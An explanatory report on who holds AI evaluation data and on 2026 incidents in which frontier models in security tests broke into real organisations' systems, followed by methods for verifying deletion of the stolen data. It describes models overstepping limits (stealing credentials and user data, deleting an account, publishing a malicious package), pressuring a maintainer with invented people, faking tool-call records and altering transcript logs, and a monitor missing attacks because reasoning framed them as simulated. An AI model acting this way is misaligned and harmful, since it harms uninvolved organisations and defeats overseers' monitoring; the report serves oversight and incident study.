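| Google Workspace | Email and documents | Draft findings and correspondence with developers |
| Slack | Internal messages | Discussion of results, under codenames |
| GitHub | Source code | Test code and the private copies made for an evaluation |
| Bitwarden | Password management | Encrypted passwords |
| OpenAI | AI tool | Whatever staff put into it |

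The developer has a contract with METR but probably none with Datadog covering METR's logs, so it relies on METR to choose and supervise these companies. METR says it signs non-disclosure agreements before sharing information with third parties, and it reviews critical vendors every year. METR's auditor did not examine Amazon's controls. METR instead reads the report from Amazon's auditor, so the developer relies on METR's reading of that report for assurance about those controls.

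Codenames and encryption limit what suppliers can learn. A Slack message about playful-panda doesn't identify the developer, and Google can't read a document that only METR's authorised devices can decrypt. Both measures have gaps. A transcript may include the model's real name, and a monitoring log can show a burst of activity shortly before a well-known release even if it contains none of the model's output.

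Some suppliers also compete with the developers whose data they may store. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It rents servers for its platform from one of those companies and uses another's software for email. There is no evidence that either has misused this position, and a cloud company caught reading its customers' files would lose a great deal of business. But a developer may reasonably want to know whether its unreleased model's reasoning is stored on a competitor's servers and who holds the encryption keys.

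Partner institutions also hold data. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues focus mainly on who has authority over an evaluation, but the same division of labour affects custody, because the institute that runs the harness gets the full transcripts first and its partners may see only the parts they work on.

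The number of data holders is likely to grow. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with several other organisations. Each will probably use its own host, message service and monitoring company.

### When one evaluator holds rival developers' data

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR, a non-profit, had about 30 staff at the time of its 2025 audit. A spy who wanted to compare the four companies' unreleased models might find METR an easier target than four large corporations.

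METR's internal access barriers reduce this danger, because a researcher's stolen account should expose only the models that researcher was testing. The barriers can't be complete if the evaluator also compares developers, since somebody has to look at results from more than one developer. People also remember what they read, which is why Charnock and colleagues worry about know-how passing from one client to another.

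METR therefore restricts what its staff may say about developers. They should use only public information and avoid sweeping remarks, such as that a certain company has nothing close to a given capability. A competitor could learn from such a remark how far ahead it is, even without seeing any of the transcripts.

Ownership can create a similar problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator would only have to disclose the competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority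 investor can't normally read a company's client files. Still, OpenAI would have good reason to ask for a written guarantee.

Staff can also move between companies. AEF-1's checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but Bak-Coleman notes that it misses people who recently left such a job or have an offer waiting. He is mainly concerned with biased findings, but the gap also affects custody, because a researcher can read months of one company's transcripts and soon after take a job at a competitor. Disclosure over a longer period would help the developer decide whom to admit. Some journals already ask for this, and *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months.

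Each developer could hire a different evaluator, so that a break-in would expose one company's data instead of four companies' data. But no evaluator could easily compare the models under the same conditions, and there would be four organisations to secure, each with its own suppliers.

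## Real systems reached from evaluation environments in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that Irregular had built. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises against invented companies. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but the machines they were working on did. There is no sign that Irregular or any of the developers noticed the break-ins until Anthropic searched its transcripts in late July.

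### What the Claude models did

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents from six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. On 9 September, it added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | What it got into | What it took or changed | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's system | Took credentials, read one person's personal information and changed settings | It used up its token budget |
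| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company's web application | Took credentials, user data and several hundred rows of a production database; deleted a user account | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Took credentials and used them to get further in | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | One company's systems | Downloaded files and left a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |

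The Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious effects. The invented company in that exercise had almost the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on its assigned target, the model came across the real company's website and attacked it. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it downloaded every user's email address (its reasoning mentions 433 users) and collected chat histories. Anthropic's transcripts therefore contain some of this material, and any files the model saved would have been on Irregular's machines.

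Mythos 5 published a malicious package for its fictional target to install. It used PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials in the process.

Irregular and Anthropic each controlled something that contributed to the incidents. Irregular built the network, the invented companies and the target machines. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where to look for the flag. It almost certainly ran the harness too, since it attributes one problem to a fault in "our evaluation harness". In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model tried seven more times.

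The internal research model, by contrast, lost its target because the environment was configured to shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic later replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model quit without penalty, and in every replay it quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The break-in required both an open internet connection and a model with an impossible task and no way to stop.

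### From the first intrusion to the last disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic will report in July |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
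| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its report |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
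| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incident |

Anthropic published a week after its first search, which is fast. But it searched only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by then the oldest incident was about six months old. The January run and the internal research model's run used the same route to the internet. The date in the research model's reasoning is June 2026, so the route seems to have been open for at least four months.

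In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a shorter timeline. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which relies on Bloomberg's report. He was presumably counting from the day Irregular discovered the problem.

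Anthropic made contact with two of the three affected organisations described in its July report, and they hadn't detected anything either. PyPI came closest to detecting an incident when its security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. But those systems were reacting to malware in a public package library, and Anthropic later had to tell the PyPI team about the incident behind it.

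Anthropic could find the incidents because it had kept the transcripts. If it had relied on API records with the ordinary 30-day limit, a search on 23 July would have gone back only to 23 June. Its records of the January and April runs would have been gone, leaving only Irregular's.

Anthropic had the transcripts but still missed an incident in its first search. It used an AI agent to search runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access as well. It found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The machines were part of Irregular's infrastructure, so Anthropic didn't fully know which ones had a live connection and therefore where to look. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which found nothing else as severe.

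### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular learned about the problem from Anthropic and then told its other customers, notifying OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. In OpenAI's case, too, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. OpenAI adds, "based on Irregular's investigation", that the model found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI therefore seems to have depended on Irregular to learn what its model had done, whereas Anthropic had found its incidents itself.

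One of Meta's models broke into one outside organisation, which Meta didn't name, during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag exercise. Meta's spokesperson confirmed the incident in a statement to reporters after the news site The Information had reported it (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

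Google was the last lab to confirm an incident, and it confirmed the details only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. Google had known about the incident since the end of July but felt that it didn't require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

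Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three companies' systems. That would make Google's case much milder than Anthropic's, but it is unclear whose records support the claim. If Google DeepMind's stated policy of not logging outside tests still applied in May 2026, Google had no transcripts of its own to check, and the claim rests on Irregular's records.

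On 7 August, more than a week after Google heard about its incident, Irregular declined to say whether any other customers were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". An evaluator usually can't reveal a client's affairs without permission, though the refusal looks evasive in hindsight. Irregular was probably the company least free to describe what it saw, even though it was the only one with a view across all four developers' tests.

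The developers' figures add up to nine organisations: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number is probably lower, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found that the real company's system already contained user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. The accounts could have come from another Claude run, which Anthropic can check in its own transcripts, or from a competitor's model, which it could confirm only with records from Irregular or another developer.

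### One issue or several incidents

CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular published an unsigned account on a Friday in mid-August. In it, Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents".

The scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database. Irregular normally checks that its invented company names don't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known domain. In a few runs, models attacked the real domain instead of the simulated one. One model then went to another site with a similar name and found publicly posted login details. Irregular says the instructions gave the target's internal addresses and never told a model to attack the real domain. This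 is compatible with Anthropic's admission that its prompt set no limits, since telling a model where a target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

Anthropic, however, says that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The January incident came from another challenge in the same environment. A clash of names explains what Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model did, but not Mythos 5's malicious package. It also doesn't explain the behaviour of the internal research model, which attacked a stranger's machine because that machine was near its target on the network. It is also hard to see how a single name clash would lead Gemini to three companies.

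The two accounts fit together better if "issue" means the open internet connection. One configuration error could expose every challenge in the environment, and one fix would correct them all. Irregular also says that the problems arose in one of its "evaluation sets", which suggests more than one challenge. It says that its post concentrates on the name clash, so its claim about a single scenario is probably accurate for that incident and wrong for the rest. The affected organisations were dealing with separate incidents, since a security company had credentials stolen and a web business had a user account deleted.

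Irregular repeated its position in September, when it confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the events are about managing suppliers rather than what models can do, because they came from one badly configured environment and not from four labs losing control of four models. This is right about how the models got online, but it explains less about what they did next, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the internal research model stopped.

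Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Its customers are the AI developers, so this statement doesn't cover the organisations that the models broke into. OpenAI is more careful, saying that Irregular had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data", which implies that the site's own data was affected.

Irregular says in its account that it waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google didn't comment until five weeks later. Irregular may not have counted Google as relevant to the incident it was describing, or the wording may have been careless, since further down it refers to "some of the relevant parties". Either way, a reader in August would have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete.

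### Why the monitoring missed it

Anthropic and Irregular both had records that could have revealed the break-ins at the time. Anthropic concedes that they could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped.

Irregular explains that ordinary security software flags most of what the models are supposed to do in a hacking test, so an attack on a real system is one more alert among thousands. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. Reading a sample doesn't help much at that rate. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and staff read 200 at random, they have a 2% chance of picking that run, and they would then have to keep reading until the point where the model left the simulation.

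This explains well why nobody spotted the attacks in the transcripts, but less well why nobody spotted the open connection. If a machine is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is doing, and a simple rule on the network log would catch it. The rule works only if the evaluator knows which machines should be offline. Irregular says some of its evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, and Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If Irregular's staff thought the connection was intended, its traffic would have looked normal to them.

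In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real. Searching the transcripts for such statements would have found these runs soon after they finished.

Mythos 5 would have been harder to catch through monitoring, because it kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic later ran the transcript through its existing monitoring software, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor is itself an AI model, and the reasoning had led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor did catch the internal research model's run, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it was causing.

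An evaluator without access to a model's reasoning can therefore sometimes notice a break-in as well as one with access, but it is less able to explain afterwards why the model did it. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had reread the reasoning, replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, which Irregular couldn't have established from network logs, and said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

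### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI controlled nearly everything in its own July test except the models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had misconfigured the network, and no model escaped from its sandbox.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, according to UK AISI. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Irregular's rate was below 0.01%, but the two rates aren't fairly comparable, because UK AISI's agents were meant to use the internet and a faulty prompt made some of their tasks look impossible.

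In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, though some of the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The detection also depended on luck. The monitoring was a general system, not designed to watch evaluations, and the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The same attack over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, because UK AISI expected to see ordinary internet traffic.

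The alert led staff to one run, and they found the rest by reviewing the other transcripts. UK AISI could do this immediately because it had both kinds of record and didn't need to ask a developer for either.

UK AISI could also connect events that the developers would have seen only in part. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. That lab was Anthropic, since only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's API records would show its agent leaving the token and OpenAI's would show GPT-5.6 Sol reusing it, while UK AISI had both transcripts.

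### Which record gave each case away

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran both the models and the test environment, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated internal test and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test answers. OpenAI's later technical report describes earlier alerts. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert led OpenAI to shut down a compromised server, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen agents getting online without permission about a month before the first of these alerts. The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, stopped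 it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. After a third alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

| Case | Record that revealed it | Who held it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
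| Anthropic's July disclosures | Transcripts | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's January incident | Transcripts | Anthropic | About seven months |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google, through Irregular | Irregular's review of its logs, after Anthropic's warning | Irregular | Two to three months for Google |
| UK AISI | Network monitoring, then transcripts | UK AISI | Up to three days |
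| Hugging Face | The victim's own security monitoring | Hugging Face | Five days at most |

The two cases discovered within days were those in which someone was monitoring a network at the time. Transcripts provided far more detail, but only after someone had a reason to read them. OpenAI's experience also shows that an alert is of little use if the person who receives it doesn't stop the test.

Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team. The organisations in the Irregular cases seem to have been easier targets. Irregular says that the domain in its scenario lacked several common security practices, and the Claude models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. A model that leaves its test environment and tries many systems will tend to get into those with the weakest security. The organisations that run those systems are also the least likely to read their own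 logs, so evaluators and developers can't count on them to report a break-in.

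## How the removal of data can be checked

Suppose a model under test breaks into a stranger's customer database and prints 300 rows, which are now in a transcript on the developer's servers. The database's owner learns about the break-in, asks the developer to delete every copy, and wants evidence of the deletion. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company left Anthropic with several hundred such rows.

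Deleting one file takes seconds. Finding the other copies takes much longer, and nobody can fully prove to the owner that none are left.

### Where the copies could be

| Place | How the rows get there | What makes removal hard |
|---|---|---|
| API logs | The harness sends the rows again with every later request | One run can leave hundreds of copies |
| Caches | The servers keep processed text to save work | The contents are numbers that nobody can search for a name |
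| Flagged-content stores | A classifier treats the run as a real attack | Retention is longer and few staff have access |
| Research copies | Staff copy the transcript to study or replay it | Each replay creates a new transcript |
| Backups | Automated systems copy whole disks or databases | Removing one record may mean rewriting the backup |
| Files shared with investigators | The developer gives outsiders copies or access | The developer doesn't control what they save |
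| Training sets | Someone adds the transcript to the data for a later model | The rows sit among millions of other documents |
| Model weights | The developer trains a model on that data | There is no file or row to delete |

Investigating a leak can create more copies of the leaked data than people expect. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incident transcripts, for example, each replay produced a new transcript that began with the old material. Unless staff remove personal data first, experiments like these copy it into many new records.

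The evaluator has to search its own transcripts, disks and backups, and a model with internet access can also leave copies with companies that have nothing to do with the test. OpenAI reports that in the Hugging Face break-in, an agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and others returned results through public paste sites. OpenAI ran that test itself, but a model could do the same from an evaluator's machines. The developer can ask a website to take a file down, but it can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

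### What the companies have said about deletion

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular have explained, in varying detail, how the models got online. None appears to have said publicly whether it has deleted the data the models took in the Irregular tests.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was working with two of the affected organisations "to remediate". It also promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations. It did not mention deletion. Its agreement to share transcripts with METR shows that it still had them in September.

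OpenAI did not mention deletion either when it described its Irregular incident on 4 August. It said that Irregular's audit was continuing and that the problems were "no longer active". It has been more specific about the Hugging Face case, where it preserved the files agents had left in one outside account and then removed them from public view. But on 2 September, a week after OpenAI published its technical report, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company still had not explained what became of the stolen credentials and data, "what was retained, and where it went".

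In a letter of 10 August, Casar and 21 other members of Congress had similarly asked Anthropic what data the models accessed, retained or exposed. Casar wrote in a follow-up that most of the letter's questions had not been fully answered, but did not list this one among the examples, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's private reply dealt with it.

Meta has said the least. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service and that Meta was investigating, but the quoted statement doesn't cover what the model took. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked whether Meta was confident that it had identified the full extent of the access, but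 not whether it had deleted anything. The senator also requested complete transcripts, which would put another copy of any stolen data in a Senate office.

Irregular told Reuters that there were "no current open issues", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). That seems to refer to the test environment. Irregular could have closed every unintended internet connection and still have a third party's database on a saved disk.

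An affected organisation can't tell from the public statements whether a company has deleted the data. The company may have deleted it without saying so, or kept everything because its lawyers told it to, so this silence isn't evidence of carelessness.

### Searching for the copies

Anthropic's two searches of its transcripts are the best public example of a search on this scale, although Anthropic was looking for unknown incidents, not copies of known data.

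The first search missed the January incident because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it, so reading the others more carefully would not have helped.

The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, had two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

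Anthropic knew about all four incidents before its wide search, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* gives the impression that it needed the search to find them. They were therefore a small test of the search, which found all four. But a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. The people who designed Anthropic's search also knew what those four looked like. The result is reassuring about common incidents but much less so about rare, unfamiliar ones.

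A developer looking for 300 known rows has an easier job in one respect, because it can extract the email addresses from the transcript and search every store for them with an ordinary program. This requires no AI model and little judgement. The list of addresses is another copy of the personal data, so the developer should delete it after the search.

An exact search misses data that has changed form. Agents in the Hugging Face case wrote messages into folder names. They also had a website turn stolen data into a picture, which they read back. Summaries of older turns cause the same problem, and Mythos 5's run went through two rounds of summarising.

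The records may also have gaps. METR (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face break-in with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that its datasets were missing some of the communication and activity. METR had so much text that it had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Casar wrote to OpenAI that investigators also caught agents faking records of tool calls and trying to alter transcript logs. A developer that relies only on transcripts could miss copies that would show up in a network log or on a disk.

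Where the search runs also matters. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its break-in with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands it had to submit. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept attacker data and credentials from leaving its systems. A developer can likewise keep the data in its own systems by searching with its own model, but an evaluator that sends its transcripts to an outside AI service gives one more party a copy of the data.

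### Why a random sample isn't enough

A developer might prefer to read a random sample instead of searching everything. Suppose its staff read 3,000 random records from the 481 million and find no stolen data. If a share *p* of all the records contained some, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

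(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If a sample of 3,000 from the 481 million records contained no copies of the data, the 95% upper bound on the share of copies would be 0.1%, or 481,000 records. The sample would therefore rule out little except very widespread copying. If there were 250 copies, as in the earlier example of one record that the harness keeps sending back, the sample would have about a 0.16% chance of including any of them.

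Scanning the whole archive would be simpler than reading a larger sample. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten remaining copies, staff would have to read about 26% of the archive, or 125 million records. If only one copy remained, they would have to read 95% of the archive.

Statistics are more useful for testing the search. Staff could plant 300 fake rows across the stores, some of them shortened, reformatted or turned into images, and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 300, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of copies like those. The result wouldn't cover a store missing from the list, and Anthropic's first search failed because a store was missing.

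### Erasing what the search finds

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually just marks the space as free, and the contents stay until something else overwrites them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this problem in SP 800-88, its guidance on sanitising storage media, which it last revised in September 2025. The guidance distinguishes three levels:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery with ordinary tools, for example by overwriting everything that a user can reach.
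- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory.
- **Destroy** does the same and leaves the device unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives than on older magnetic disks. A solid-state drive spreads writes around to reduce wear, so the new data may be written elsewhere while the old data stays where ordinary software can't reach it. These drives often have a built-in command for erasing everything, but the developer has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

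Wiping a whole device is also poorly suited to deleting 300 rows. Developers and evaluators keep many runs on shared storage, often on rented servers, and they can't destroy the disks of a cloud provider such as Amazon to remove one customer's database.

Destroying an encryption key is often more practical than erasing every copy of the data. If the developer encrypts each run under a separate key before saving it, destroying that key makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable, including copies in old backups that nobody has located. NIST accepts this as a form of purging under certain conditions.

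Destroying the encryption key makes the data unrecoverable only if strong encryption was in place before the rows reached the disk and every copy of the key is destroyed, including any in a key backup. It doesn't remove text that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere, such as a researcher's replay or a message quoting the transcript. If one key protects the whole archive, the developer can't destroy it without losing millions of unrelated records.

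On 19 July, OpenAI's agents came across an encrypted signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and they used it to regain administrator access. The encryption gave no protection because the material needed to decrypt the key was in the same cache.

### Evidence for the owner of the data

The developer can show the owner a deletion log, which records what it erased, when, and on whose instructions. The log is harder to falsify if each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. If the developer regularly gives the newest hash to an outsider, it can't quietly rewrite the older entries. The log is good evidence that the system carried out certain commands, but not that the list of copies was complete.

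A certificate of destruction is a signed statement that someone erased certain data, and it normally lists the device, the method and the person responsible. Its value is mostly legal, because a false certificate gives the owner grounds to sue. The wording can also exclude some copies. In its data agreement for schools, Anthropic promises to destroy confidential information on request, except for copies kept to comply with the law and copies in automated backups. That agreement doesn't govern evaluations, but a certificate based on similar terms could be true even if the 300 rows remained in a backup.

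An outside auditor can go further by restoring a backup and searching it for the rows, or by checking that data encrypted with a destroyed key can no longer be read. This is probably the best evidence an owner can realistically get, though the auditor can check only the systems it knows about. There is precedent for the access it would need. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation. Casar objects that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Investigations tend to produce many copies, and a deletion audit with similar limits would miss any that staff made after the period it examined.

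*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a stronger check for small devices. A verifier fills the device's entire memory with random data, then requests a checksum that the device can compute only from all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept *k* bits of old data would have no room for *k* bits of the new data and would have to guess them, with a 2⁻ᵏ chance of success. Keeping 300 rows of 100 bytes each would mean guessing 240,000 bits, so the chance of passing would be negligible.

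The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and if the device can't get help from another machine during the test. A sensor with one memory chip can meet both conditions. In a data centre, staff can add a disk or send the rows to another building before the test starts.

Even a better test of the developer's machines couldn't show that no copy of the data remains, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If a developer saved the rows to a memory stick before erasing every other known copy, its servers, logs and checksums could be identical to those of a developer that kept nothing. Broadbent and Islam showed in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) that someone who receives a message encoded in quantum states can prove that they have deleted it, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. This doesn't help with transcripts,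 which are ordinary files.

The owner therefore has to rely partly on evidence about what happened before the deletion. A hidden copy is less likely if few people could open the transcript, the system logged every export, and attestation confirms which software handled the data. The developer can't create that evidence after the owner complains.

### Data that has reached a model

If the developer has trained a model on the transcript, deleting the transcript does not remove what the model learned from it. The most reliable check is to look at the training data rather than the model. A developer that keeps a list of the files used in each training run can search those files for the transcript.

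Promises not to train on API customers' data don't cover transcripts from a harness that the developer runs itself. Some incidents also happen during training, as when an OpenAI agent used an exposed Hugging Face token in May. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turn out, such a run is already training material, so there may be no later chance to exclude it.

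A canary string makes the training data easier to check. It is a long random string that an evaluator puts in its task files and that should appear nowhere else. The developer can drop any document that contains the string, along with any stranger's rows in it. This fails if someone copies the rows without the string.

Testing a model for canaries can also provide evidence of whether it was trained on the task files. Suppose the evaluator picks one string at random from a million candidates, puts it in the task files, and later measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate. If the model was never trained on the chosen string, that string has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first. Ranking first is therefore strong evidence of training. A middling rank is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the string, because a model can be trained on a string once without noticeably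 learning it.

The owner of the database didn't plant any canaries, but could try membership inference, which tests whether a particular text is suspiciously easy for a model to predict. However, a text may be easy to predict for other reasons, such as a common name with a predictable email address. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate would require training a second frontier model without the text for comparison, which nobody does. The researchers consider randomly chosen canaries sound because the random choice provides the missing comparison.

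Membership inference is also not very accurate. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), tested powerful attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attacks would pick the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin flip. A positive result might justify asking to see the training data, but a negative one shouldn't reassure the owner much.

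Models are more likely to memorise data that is repeated in training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once. If a developer trained on raw API logs, a record that the harness had sent 250 times would be at much greater risk of memorisation than the same record in a single transcript. Removing duplicates before training is an easy precaution.

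The surest way to remove data that a model has learned is to retrain it without that data, from a point before the data was introduced. This can be very expensive. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the trained model, and researchers test it by trying to recover the information.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight in four bits. This is probably because the methods change each weight so little that rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds it to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.5 either way.

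Deeb and Roger used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that the retraining had not revealed. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the information must still have been in the weights.

Keeping data out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted learning the material during up to 300 million tokens of further training on it. These experiments concern whole subjects or large sets of facts, and 300 rows might be easier to remove. Still, a model's refusal to repeat the rows is poor evidence that they have been removed.

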